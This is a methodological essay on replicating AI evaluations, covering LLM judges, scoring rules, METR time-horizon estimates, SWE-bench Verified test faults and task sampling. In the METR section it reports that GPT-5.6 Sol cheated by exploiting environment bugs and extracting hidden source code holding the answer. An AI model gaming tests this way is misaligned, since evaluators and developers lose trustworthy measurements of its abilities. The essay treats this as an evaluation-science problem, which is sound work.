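Counting Starace's interrupted attempts as failures was a scoring decision. It halved the gap between two scaffolds, although nobody ran the model again.

In Machery's scheme, the grader counts as the measurement. If the original claim was not about one particular grader, a second team that uses another grader of the same kind has done a measurement replication. If the team changes the rule for what counts as success, it has usually done an extension, because it now measures something else. A team that only recalculates a score from old runs has not resampled anything, so it has not replicated the evaluation.

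A team can resample the graders without rerunning the model. Suppose three biologists mark a model's saved answers, and a second team gives the same answers to three other biologists. The repeat tests whether the first score depended on who marked the answers.

### Another grader of the same kind

A new grader would make little difference on The Last Ones, where grading is mechanical. The choice of grader matters more when a model writes free text, such as a laboratory protocol, and another language model (a "judge") grades it.

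To measure how much the choice of judge matters, *Ask Which, Not How Good* had nine judges rate answers to chat benchmark questions from 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt. Each judge rated every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The analysis uses generalizability theory to separate the effects of the system, the question and the judge, their interactions, and random variation between repeated ratings.

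When two systems have the same questions and judges, the difficulty of the questions and the harshness of the judges cancel out of the comparison. The squared error that remains in each system's average is

*V*sq/*n*q + *V*sj/*n*j + *V*sqj/(*n*q *n*j) + *V*r/(*n*q *n*j *n*r).

*V*sq, *V*sj and *V*sqj are the interactions between system (s), question (q) and judge (j), *V*r is the variance between repeated ratings, and the *n*s are the numbers of questions, judges and ratings.

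The number of questions appears in every term except *V*sj/*n*j. For example, a judge that favors long answers will overrate a wordy system on every question. Adding questions makes the estimate of that judge's average score for the system more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Adding judges helps because their biases differ and partly average out.

On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, one judge could reliably detect a difference of 0.63 points between two systems with 30 questions, and 0.54 points with 80. The published variances imply that even an unlimited number of questions would only bring this down to about 0.47. Reliability, here the share of the variance in average ratings that comes from lasting differences between systems, has a similar limit. With one judge and unlimited questions it approaches

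*V*s/(*V*s + *V*sj),

where *V*s is the variance between systems. This was 0.60 on MT-Bench. A second judge would raise the limit to 0.75.

These figures depend on which judges are in the population. The nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the single-judge limit on MT-Bench rose to 0.798, just below the conventional target of 0.8, and the limits for the other three question sets were all above 0.8. A second team therefore needs to know which judges the first team would have accepted.

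It also needs judges that differ from the original. When the study used the same model through another provider, the two versions disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct current models did. In a separate panel of open-weight judges, models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family. Replacing a judge with a closely related model therefore resamples the judge, but only weakly tests whether the result depends on which judge is used.

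A judge's harshness, like the easiness of a task set, no longer cancels out when a developer compares one model's score with a threshold. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below. Yet the judges' marks correlated about equally well with the human ones (0.47 to 0.56), so an evaluator who checked only correlations would have missed the difference in harshness.

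Both studies concern ordinary writing, so judges may disagree either more or less about a cyberattack plan. But if one acceptable judge would give a model 40% and another 60%, whether the model passes a 50% threshold depends on which judge is used.

### New wording and new judge versions

A second team might keep the judge but reword its instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats typos, extra line breaks and synonyms as harmless variations that a reliable judge should withstand. But it treats reordering the items in a rubric or changing how the task is framed as creating a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests.

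*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) moved the exceptions in a safety policy from individual clauses to a section at the front, without changing their content. This reversed up to 9.1% of a judge's verdicts, beyond those that changed on a simple rerun. Choi and colleagues would probably call the rearranged policy a new instrument, but Machery might not. If the original claim was that a model's answers break the policy, either layout is an acceptable way to state that policy, and the reversed verdicts are a reason to doubt the claim.

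The effect of rewording can vary even within one study. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking instructions in Portuguese, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to harsh (a rank correlation of 0.89). With English essays and instructions, the correlation was only 0.56.

A judge whose verdicts depend little on its rubric would easily pass a paraphrase test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria in a medical rubric, which should have reversed the verdicts. The judge kept its original verdict in 83.2% of cases for answers from one model and 67.8% for answers from another. A team that tests harmless changes to the rubric should therefore also test some that ought to change the verdicts.

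Judges also change between versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges and found a shift in harshness every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. An unchanged model evaluated before and after this update would have seemed to get much worse. A newer judge, like a newer snapshot of the model under test, is not a random draw, so a repeat intended to keep the judge fixed must use the same version.

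Keeping the same judge isn't always possible. The provider withdrew one of Sunkavalli's judges partway through the study. A team can prepare for this by saving some answers and having both the old and new judges mark them while both are available. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100.

### Changing what counts as success

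In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate (AISI uses 80%). Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR (2026) reports three estimates, depending on how it scored those attempts.

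| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and every estimate comes from the same attempts. In the notation used for Machery's definition, METR changed *f* and kept *r*, so the differences come entirely from the scoring rule. If another team ran Sol again and counted cheating as success, it would change both *f* and *r*, and the repeat would be an extension. An estimate of 270 hours from that repeat would not show that METR's estimate of 11.3 hours was unreliable. The team could separate the effects of the two changes by also scoring its new runs under METR's usual rule.

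No rule is clearly best. Counting cheating as failure gives Sol no credit for tasks it could have done honestly. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, one could argue that a model that steals the answer isn't trying to do the task, so evaluators should discard the attempt, as they would a refusal. But discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

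Counting cheating as success makes more sense for some dangers than for others. A criminal attacking a company can use any weakness in its network, including one a test designer overlooked, but won't find an answer key there. Evaluators could credit a model for exploiting an overlooked weakness but not for using an answer key, as long as they write this distinction into the claim before they see the results.

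Two teams could both use METR's rule and still apply it differently, because they could disagree about whether the same transcript shows cheating. METR also thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A team that changed only the wording could therefore get a longer horizon simply because Sol cheated less. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and it relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

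Rewriting the scoring program in another programming language doesn't change the measurement if the new program gives the same verdict on every possible run. Asking judges which of two answers is better, instead of having them rate each answer separately, does change it. In a small trial with 11 systems, *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that this switch raised the single-judge limit on reliability to 0.986. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, and a developer who knows that one attack plan is better than another still doesn't know whether either would work.

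### Recalculating the score from old runs

METR's earlier estimates changed in March 2026 because of a mistake in the analysis. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software also contained a penalty on large values of *β*, which made the curves too flat. Strong models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their curves reach 50% near the longest tasks or beyond them, and a flatter curve reaches it later.

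METR (2026) removed the effect of the penalty on 3 March, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% without any new runs. The correction was not a failed replication, because the models had done exactly what METR originally recorded. New runs could not have revealed the mistake if METR had analysed them with the same software.

Checking the calculation can therefore be more useful than repeating the experiment, and it is much cheaper. Outsiders can also do this check because, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the analysis code and raw data are public. Running the same code on the same data is an attempted reproduction, while trying a different formula shows how much the estimate depends on METR's choice of formula.

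A model's score can depend on the scoring formula in unexpected ways. METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This should only make the model look better, but its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those odd failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

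Most of these alternatives stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of formula, and testing that requires new tasks.

The human times are another measurement a team could redraw. METR bases them on people who did the tasks under timed conditions or, where it has no successful attempt, on a researcher's estimate. It calculates that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Another team that timed new people on the same tasks would have a measurement replication, even if it reused METR's existing records of the models' runs. METR's own correction used the original times and runs.

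### A fault that every rerun repeats

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs. A model receives a description of the bug and the faulty code, and succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

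The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

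The 138 problems were unusually hard for models, so the rate of faults in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500, even though many engineers had checked for such faults when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, with three reviewing each problem.

Failing a problem 64 times would normally be strong evidence that a model can't solve it, but many of these failures came from faulty tests. Running o3 another 64 times would have produced more such failures, and very often a better scaffold or a stronger model would have too. Feest calls this systematic error. Even new problems might not have helped if the team had written them by the same procedure, because tests designed around one programmer's fix tend to reject other fixes. The engineers found the faults by reading the problems and tests.

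The tests could also favour models whose training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the software's release notes. A higher score on such problems may come from memory as well as skill.

Language-model judges can have similar faults. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) compares two Japanese versions of a medical benchmark, one translated and one that clinicians had adapted to Japan. In a case of acute chest pain, the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers, three from each of 18 models, met that criterion. Under the adapted rubric, 48 of the same answers met it, so the perfect agreement across models and runs had been a sign of a bad criterion.

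### What new runs can show with the old grader

A repeat that resamples only the runs can't show whether the grader is right, and more runs can make a wrong score look more certain. Suppose a model completes an attack in 40% of runs, but the grader wrongly rejects half of its successes. The score will be about 20%, and after 1,000 runs the 95% interval will be roughly 17.5% to 22.5%. A developer with a threshold of 30% would wrongly conclude that the model was well below it.

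Graders can also be too generous. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers for particular points. The grader credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. At the same error rates, a model whose answers contained 30% of the required points would score about 37% on every repeat.

Consistency statistics won't reveal such errors. Zhu calculated a standard reliability coefficient of 0.522 from Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 from error-free verdicts. With one judge and one set of instructions, the data contain no variation that comes from the judge alone, so Zhu argues that evaluators must vary the judge or its instructions, or compare its verdicts with known correct answers.

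A second team can check the grader without many new runs. People can mark a random sample of the saved transcripts, including both passes and failures, without seeing the original verdicts. If they check 60 failures and the grader was right on all of them, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the grader's failure verdicts are wrong. The team should also examine any task that every model fails, because a broken grader would produce the same result as a real lack of ability.

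## What if nothing was drawn at random?

A team can easily check a random sample of saved transcripts, because it has all of them and a computer can pick 60. Most other parts of an evaluation can't be sampled this way because there is no complete list to draw from. Nobody could list every prompt that might lead a model through a network attack, for example. Instead, specialists write the tasks by hand, the team tunes the prompt until it works, and the scaffold is usually whatever software the team already has.

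Runs are the main part of an evaluation that is sampled at random. Ten runs with new seeds are a random sample of what one model snapshot would do under the same settings. A claim that goes beyond that set-up also treats the tasks, prompts or scaffolds as samples, although nobody drew them at random.

### Are human participants any different?

Machery replies that random sampling is an idealisation in experiments on people too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, for example, did not draw their 60 students at random from all people. Machery admits that the population of possible probability problems is vague, but he thinks the population of participants is just as vague. If psychologists may treat their participants as a sample, evaluators may do the same with their tasks.

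This shows that evaluators are in the same position as psychologists, but not that either group is entitled to generalise. The political scientists Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix suggest two explanations for why experiments on very different groups of people can give similar average results. The effect may be about the same for everyone, or it may vary in ways unrelated to who takes part. Munger, who quotes their paper, thinks selection bias undermines its case for generalising, but the two explanations are useful whether or not he is right.

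Both conditions follow from a simple formula. Suppose that a model solves each possible task with some probability *p*, and that each task has some chance *w* of ending up in the test. The expected score is then approximately

average *p* + Cov(*w*, *p*) / average *w*.

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *p*), is positive if tasks that are easier for the model are also more likely to get into the test. It is zero if all tasks are equally easy, or if easiness is unrelated to selection. Suppose that half of all possible tasks are easy and half are hard, and that a model solves 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its true average is 40%. If the team that writes the test is three times as likely to write an easy task as a hard one, the expected score is 50%, however many tasks the team writes. A second team with the same habits would also get about 50% and would wrongly take this as confirmation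 of the wider claim.

Evaluators select tasks in ways that could affect the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its July 2026 advice for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025)ve explain that for inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 evaluations, they prefer evaluations that are hard for the leading models and show differences between them. That is sensible for comparing models, but it makes selection depend directly on difficulty.

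Machery's reply is therefore most convincing when the effect hardly depends on the sample. Fitelson contrasts "portable" effects, which look similar across populations (such as those in low-level perception), with effects that depend strongly on context (such as those of educational treatments). AI agents' scores seem closer to the context-dependent kind, since a new scaffold moved one model's score by 28 points in Starace's study.

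### Generalising without a random sample

Fletcher and colleagues object that Machery misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalisation, and that his account therefore permits too few conclusions. The objection has some support from chemistry. A chemist who melts one pure sample of lead can draw a conclusion about lead everywhere, because pure samples of an element melt at the same temperature under the same pressure. Random sampling is also not always enough, since a random sample of company networks in 2026 would not show how a model would do against those of 2030.

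The chemist knows which differences matter. Random sampling lets people generalise within one population when they lack that knowledge. Fletcher and colleagues are right that evaluators could generalise without random sampling, but evaluators seldom know enough to do so. Keller and colleagues found that human difficulty ratings poorly predicted which questions were hard for models. Evaluators can generalise more safely over small details, such as the name of the simulated company, if a few trials show that changing them has no effect.

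The statistician Ronald Fisher raised a related problem decades earlier. His rivals Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson interpreted a test's error rate as the share of errors in an imagined series of repeats that all sample the same population. Rubin (2020), in *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?*, explains Fisher's objection with the example of a factory inspector who tests 100 light bulbs from a batch of 10,000. The inspector knows which bulbs belong to the batch, but a psychologist can't be as certain which population was sampled, because the same participants belong to several at once, as the Salzburg students did. Fisher warned that the first population to come to mind "may be quite misleading".

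If a second sample of bulbs gives a different result, the inspector can attribute the difference to chance. The psychologist must also consider that the repeat may have sampled a different population. Evaluators are in the inspector's position when their claim is about 400 listed tasks, and in the psychologist's when it is about attacks on small companies. A developer that compares a score with a safety threshold is making the same kind of decision as the inspector, but often knows no more about the population than the psychologist does. Rubin accepts that researchers have to make educated guesses about which repeats are equivalent, as long as they admit the guesses may be wrong.

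Hudson uses this vagueness to object to Machery's account. He argues that if nobody can specify a population exactly, two teams may never sample the same one, and every repeat becomes an extension. Yet scientists have long carried out replications without such precision. Machery's remedy is for experimenters to describe their populations more carefully.

Hudson's conclusion is too strong for AI evaluations, because new runs of the same snapshot under the same settings come from the same population. A vague population can also have clear members. No exact size separates small companies from larger ones, but a company with 20 employees is small, and two teams could agree to simulate only clear cases. His objection is much stronger for scaffolds and prompts, because evaluators have no agreed rule for what belongs in the population or how common each kind is. If two teams use different scaffolds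 and get different results, nobody can tell whether the second result is a failed replication or an extension.

### Choosing from a list

When evaluators have a finite list of tasks, they can choose some at random and draw conclusions about the whole list. If they choose *n* tasks from a list of *N*, and the model would solve a share *p* of the list, the standard error of its score is

√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ].

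This assumes that the model always gives the same result on the same task. The second fraction shrinks toward zero as the team tests more of the list, because fewer results remain unknown.

Abbas and colleagues rely on this kind of sampling. When volunteers add an evaluation to the collection, they run a leading model on it and check that the score is within 5% of the published one. They use the whole set if they can afford to, but often use a random subset that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the data. Suppose the full set has 500 questions and the model solves 300. A correct copy of the evaluation would still miss the published score by more than 5 percentage points about 45% of the time with 50 questions, and about 21% with 100. Abbas and colleagues say that such subsets add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

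Splitting the task list at random can also protect a score from prompt tuning. The International Network recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. The evaluators must not look at the last set while they tune. With a list of 100 tasks, this might leave 25 for the final score, and the 95% margin of error around a score of 60% would be about 17 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb because the number of tasks in each set is what matters.

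Choosing tasks at random from a list cannot correct a bias in how people compiled the list. If they wrote too many easy tasks, a random subset will contain too many as well.

### Writing a recipe

A written recipe can support a wider conclusion, because it defines a population that no one has to list. Suppose that evaluators want to test whether an agent can follow a trail of information through a set of files, a harmless skill. They could write a program that creates each task as follows:

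1. Choose one of ten themes, such as a bakery or a library.
2. Create 50 folders, with one note in each, and tell the agent where to start.
3. Choose a trail length from two to six links, each with equal probability. Every note on the trail names the next folder, and the last note contains a word from a list of 1,000.
4. Fill the other folders with false trails that end in different words.
5. Check that only one word can be reached from the starting folder. If there are more, start again.

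The agent passes if it reports the right word. The rules, lists and probabilities are fixed, while the themes, trails and words vary from task to task. A second team replicates the evaluation if it runs the same program with a new seed and keeps the other fixed parts.

Suppose a model follows each link correctly with probability 0.9, so it completes a trail of *L* links with probability 0.9^*L*. Its average success rate over the five trail lengths is about 66%. If a second team used trails of four to eight links, the average would fall to about 54% with no change in the model. That team would have drawn its tasks from a different population, so its study would be an extension.

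The recipe also lets us calculate how much two teams' scores can differ by chance. If both teams generate 40 tasks and run each one once, their scores will be within about 21 points of each other 95% of the time. With 400 tasks each, that falls to about 7 points. The program can write 400 tasks as easily as 40, although running them costs ten times as much.

A recipe for prompts might be a one-page brief that states the goal, the available tools and the answer format. Several people could each write a prompt from it without seeing the others' work. The prompts would then represent what such people write, not what a determined attacker would find.

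The conclusion applies only to what the recipe can produce. Every note in the folder tasks might use the same phrase to point to the next folder, and a model could learn to search for that phrase. New seeds would never reveal the problem, because the program would use the same phrase with every seed. The International Network recommends more varied tasks for a similar reason, to reduce the effect of quirks that many tasks share.

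### Varying things on purpose

Evaluators can also deliberately choose conditions that differ from each other. The psychologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell called this "deliberate sampling for heterogeneity" in 1979. A team might test a model with three different scaffolds, two kinds of network (one with active defenders) and two styles of prompt, which makes 12 combinations. If the model succeeds in all 12, the team has good evidence that its success doesn't depend on any of those differences. If the model fails whenever the network has active defenders, the team has probably found a limit on what the model can do.

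The average over the 12 combinations has no such meaning, because nobody chose them in proportion to how often they occur. Deliberate variation therefore only weakly supports a claim such as "the model succeeds 30% of the time". It is more useful for testing a claim that a model cannot do something, because a single success would disprove it. If one reasonable scaffold in 100 works, ten drawn at random would include a working one less than 10% of the time. Ten chosen to be as different as possible might do better, if the team has some idea which differences matter.

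### Assuming that tasks are interchangeable

A statistical model can replace the random draw with an assumption, usually that the tasks are *exchangeable*. This means the analyst knows nothing in advance that would distinguish one task from another, so shuffling their labels would not change any prediction. The analyst can then treat the tasks as draws from a common distribution and calculate a margin of error for tasks of that kind. Keller and colleagues' mixed model treats difficulty this way.

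The margin is only as good as the assumption. Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, argues that "random effects" models limit what psychologists can generalise far more than most of them appreciate, and that ignoring the limits greatly increases false positives. An evaluator could make a similar mistake with 40 tasks that are really ten variants of each of four networks. If results on the same network have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 tasks contain about as much information as

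40 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 7

independent ones. A model that solves 24 of them has a standard error of about 18 points instead of 8. The analyst can add the networks to the model as a separate source of variation, but four networks are still a very small sample.

### Cost, secrecy and access

Even with a good recipe, a second team may not be able to afford a new sample. If ten ranges took equally long, spreading 50 runs of a long cyber test over them would cost about as much in model fees as doing all 50 on one range, but someone would first have to build the other nine. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with small budgets should do first, and whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice.

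Abbas and colleagues use a rule from Evan Miller of Anthropic to avoid wasting money on reruns. They run 100 random questions ten times each, then compare the average variance between runs of the same question with the variance between the questions' average scores. Further runs add little once the first variance, divided by the number of runs per question, is far below the second. The rule works less well for long agent tasks. Abbas and colleagues note that these evaluations often have few tasks, all quite different, and that an agent may complete none of them. Contributors then have to read the records to check that a fixable fault did not cause the failures.

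Secrecy is a harder problem, because a public description of a hazardous test could help someone cause harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers leave dangerous details out of public reports, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. The statement can assure readers that the hidden details exist and are sound, but the third party's review counts as a replication only if it also runs the test.

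Keeping tasks private helps prevent *contamination*, the training of models on test material, but it can shut out other evaluators. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way for outsiders to use private test sets, so they had difficulty getting results on them. If the recipe is published instead, developers could train a model on thousands of tasks generated from it, and a later model's high score might then reflect practice at this one kind of puzzle.

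Access to a model under the right name may not be enough either. Companies that host the same model can limit how much text it takes in, or store its weights less precisely to save money. The International Network says this can materially change what the model can do, and advises evaluators to record which provider they used. It also suggests using the exploratory tasks to check for rough agreement with published scores and investigating any large difference, though with two to five tasks this check can catch only large faults.

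These checks can also make replications look more successful than they are. Abbas and colleagues investigate results that differ from the published score by more than 5%, and often find that the original authors had not published settings such as the temperature. If a team looks for faults only when its score differs from the first one, and stops once the two match, the match is weak evidence that the first score was right. The team should finish looking for faults before it sees the scores it plans to report as a replication.

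*Open-world evaluations*, in which an agent pursues a broad goal in a real setting, are even harder to repeat. Suppose an agent spends a month trying to earn money online. By the next attempt, prices, websites and other people's behaviour will have changed. A single attempt can show that success is possible, but not how often the agent would succeed. A second team could have new judges read the records, or try again and accept that the setting has changed. The International Network's advice excludes open-world evaluations, human uplift trials and tests of agents, so it covers only some of the tests that developers use to assess dangerous capabilities. The Network does say that many of its practices also suit agents.

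### What reports have to include

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they think it could easily extend to other fields. Its checklist asks developers to report:

- which threat the test concerns, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
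- the number and type of test questions, with an example;
- how people or models graded the answers, and how well graders agreed;
- the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and how the team elicited the model's abilities;
- the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other test conditions;
- how humans did on the test, or why a human comparison was not suitable;
- what would prove the developer's conclusions wrong, and whether it registered these conditions in advance.

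Some of these details would show whether a repeat used the same test. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI changed a published set of questions about laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended for its report on o3. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but a team that used the published multiple-choice version would be running a different test.

STREAM covers the quality of reports, not of evaluations, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate every result. The developer may have used a private version of the model, the scaffold or the test. The checklist also has no question about which parts of the evaluation represent a wider population. A second team could read a report that meets every requirement and still not know whether to write new tasks.

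The International Network asks evaluators to define what they are measuring and to keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs. They should also save the model version, provider, settings, prompts and exact code version. They should label each run as debugging, tuning or final testing, and record every change they made during tuning and why. A second team could use these records to repeat the search for a good prompt as well as the final test.

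The network also describes *preregistration* as best practice, meaning that evaluators write, review and approve their planned experiments and draft reports before they start setting up the model for testing. Because they don't yet know the wording of a tuned prompt at that stage, they can instead register how many people will search for it, for how long and on which tasks, and then fix the winning prompt before they open the final set.

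### What to declare in advance

A preregistered plan should specify whether each part is fixed or random and which population each random part represents. Here is how a plan might do this for the folder tasks.

| Part | Status | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Fixed | One set of weights from one provider |
| Tasks | Random | Everything the program can generate, at its stated probabilities |
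| Prompt and scaffold | Fixed | The published text and software |
| Temperature and token budget | Fixed | The stated values |
| Runs and seeds | Random | All runs under these settings |
| Grader | Fixed | An exact match with the hidden word |
| Evaluating team | Random | Any team able to run the software |

The plan should also include a basis for generalising, such as a recipe, a list or an argument that the tasks are exchangeable, because calling a part random does not make it representative.

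The plan must also state which second results would count as matching the first. If both teams run 400 folder tasks, they might agree in advance that scores within 7 points match. If the second team can run only 40, chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 points, so the rule must allow for the smaller sample. If a developer has a safety threshold, the rule could instead require both scores to fall on the same side of it, though two scores close to the threshold could fall on opposite sides by chance.

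When the test material is hazardous, the team could give the full plan and the task-writing program to a government institute before testing begins. The institute could later generate new tasks, run them on the same snapshot, and publish both scores and the rule for comparing them.
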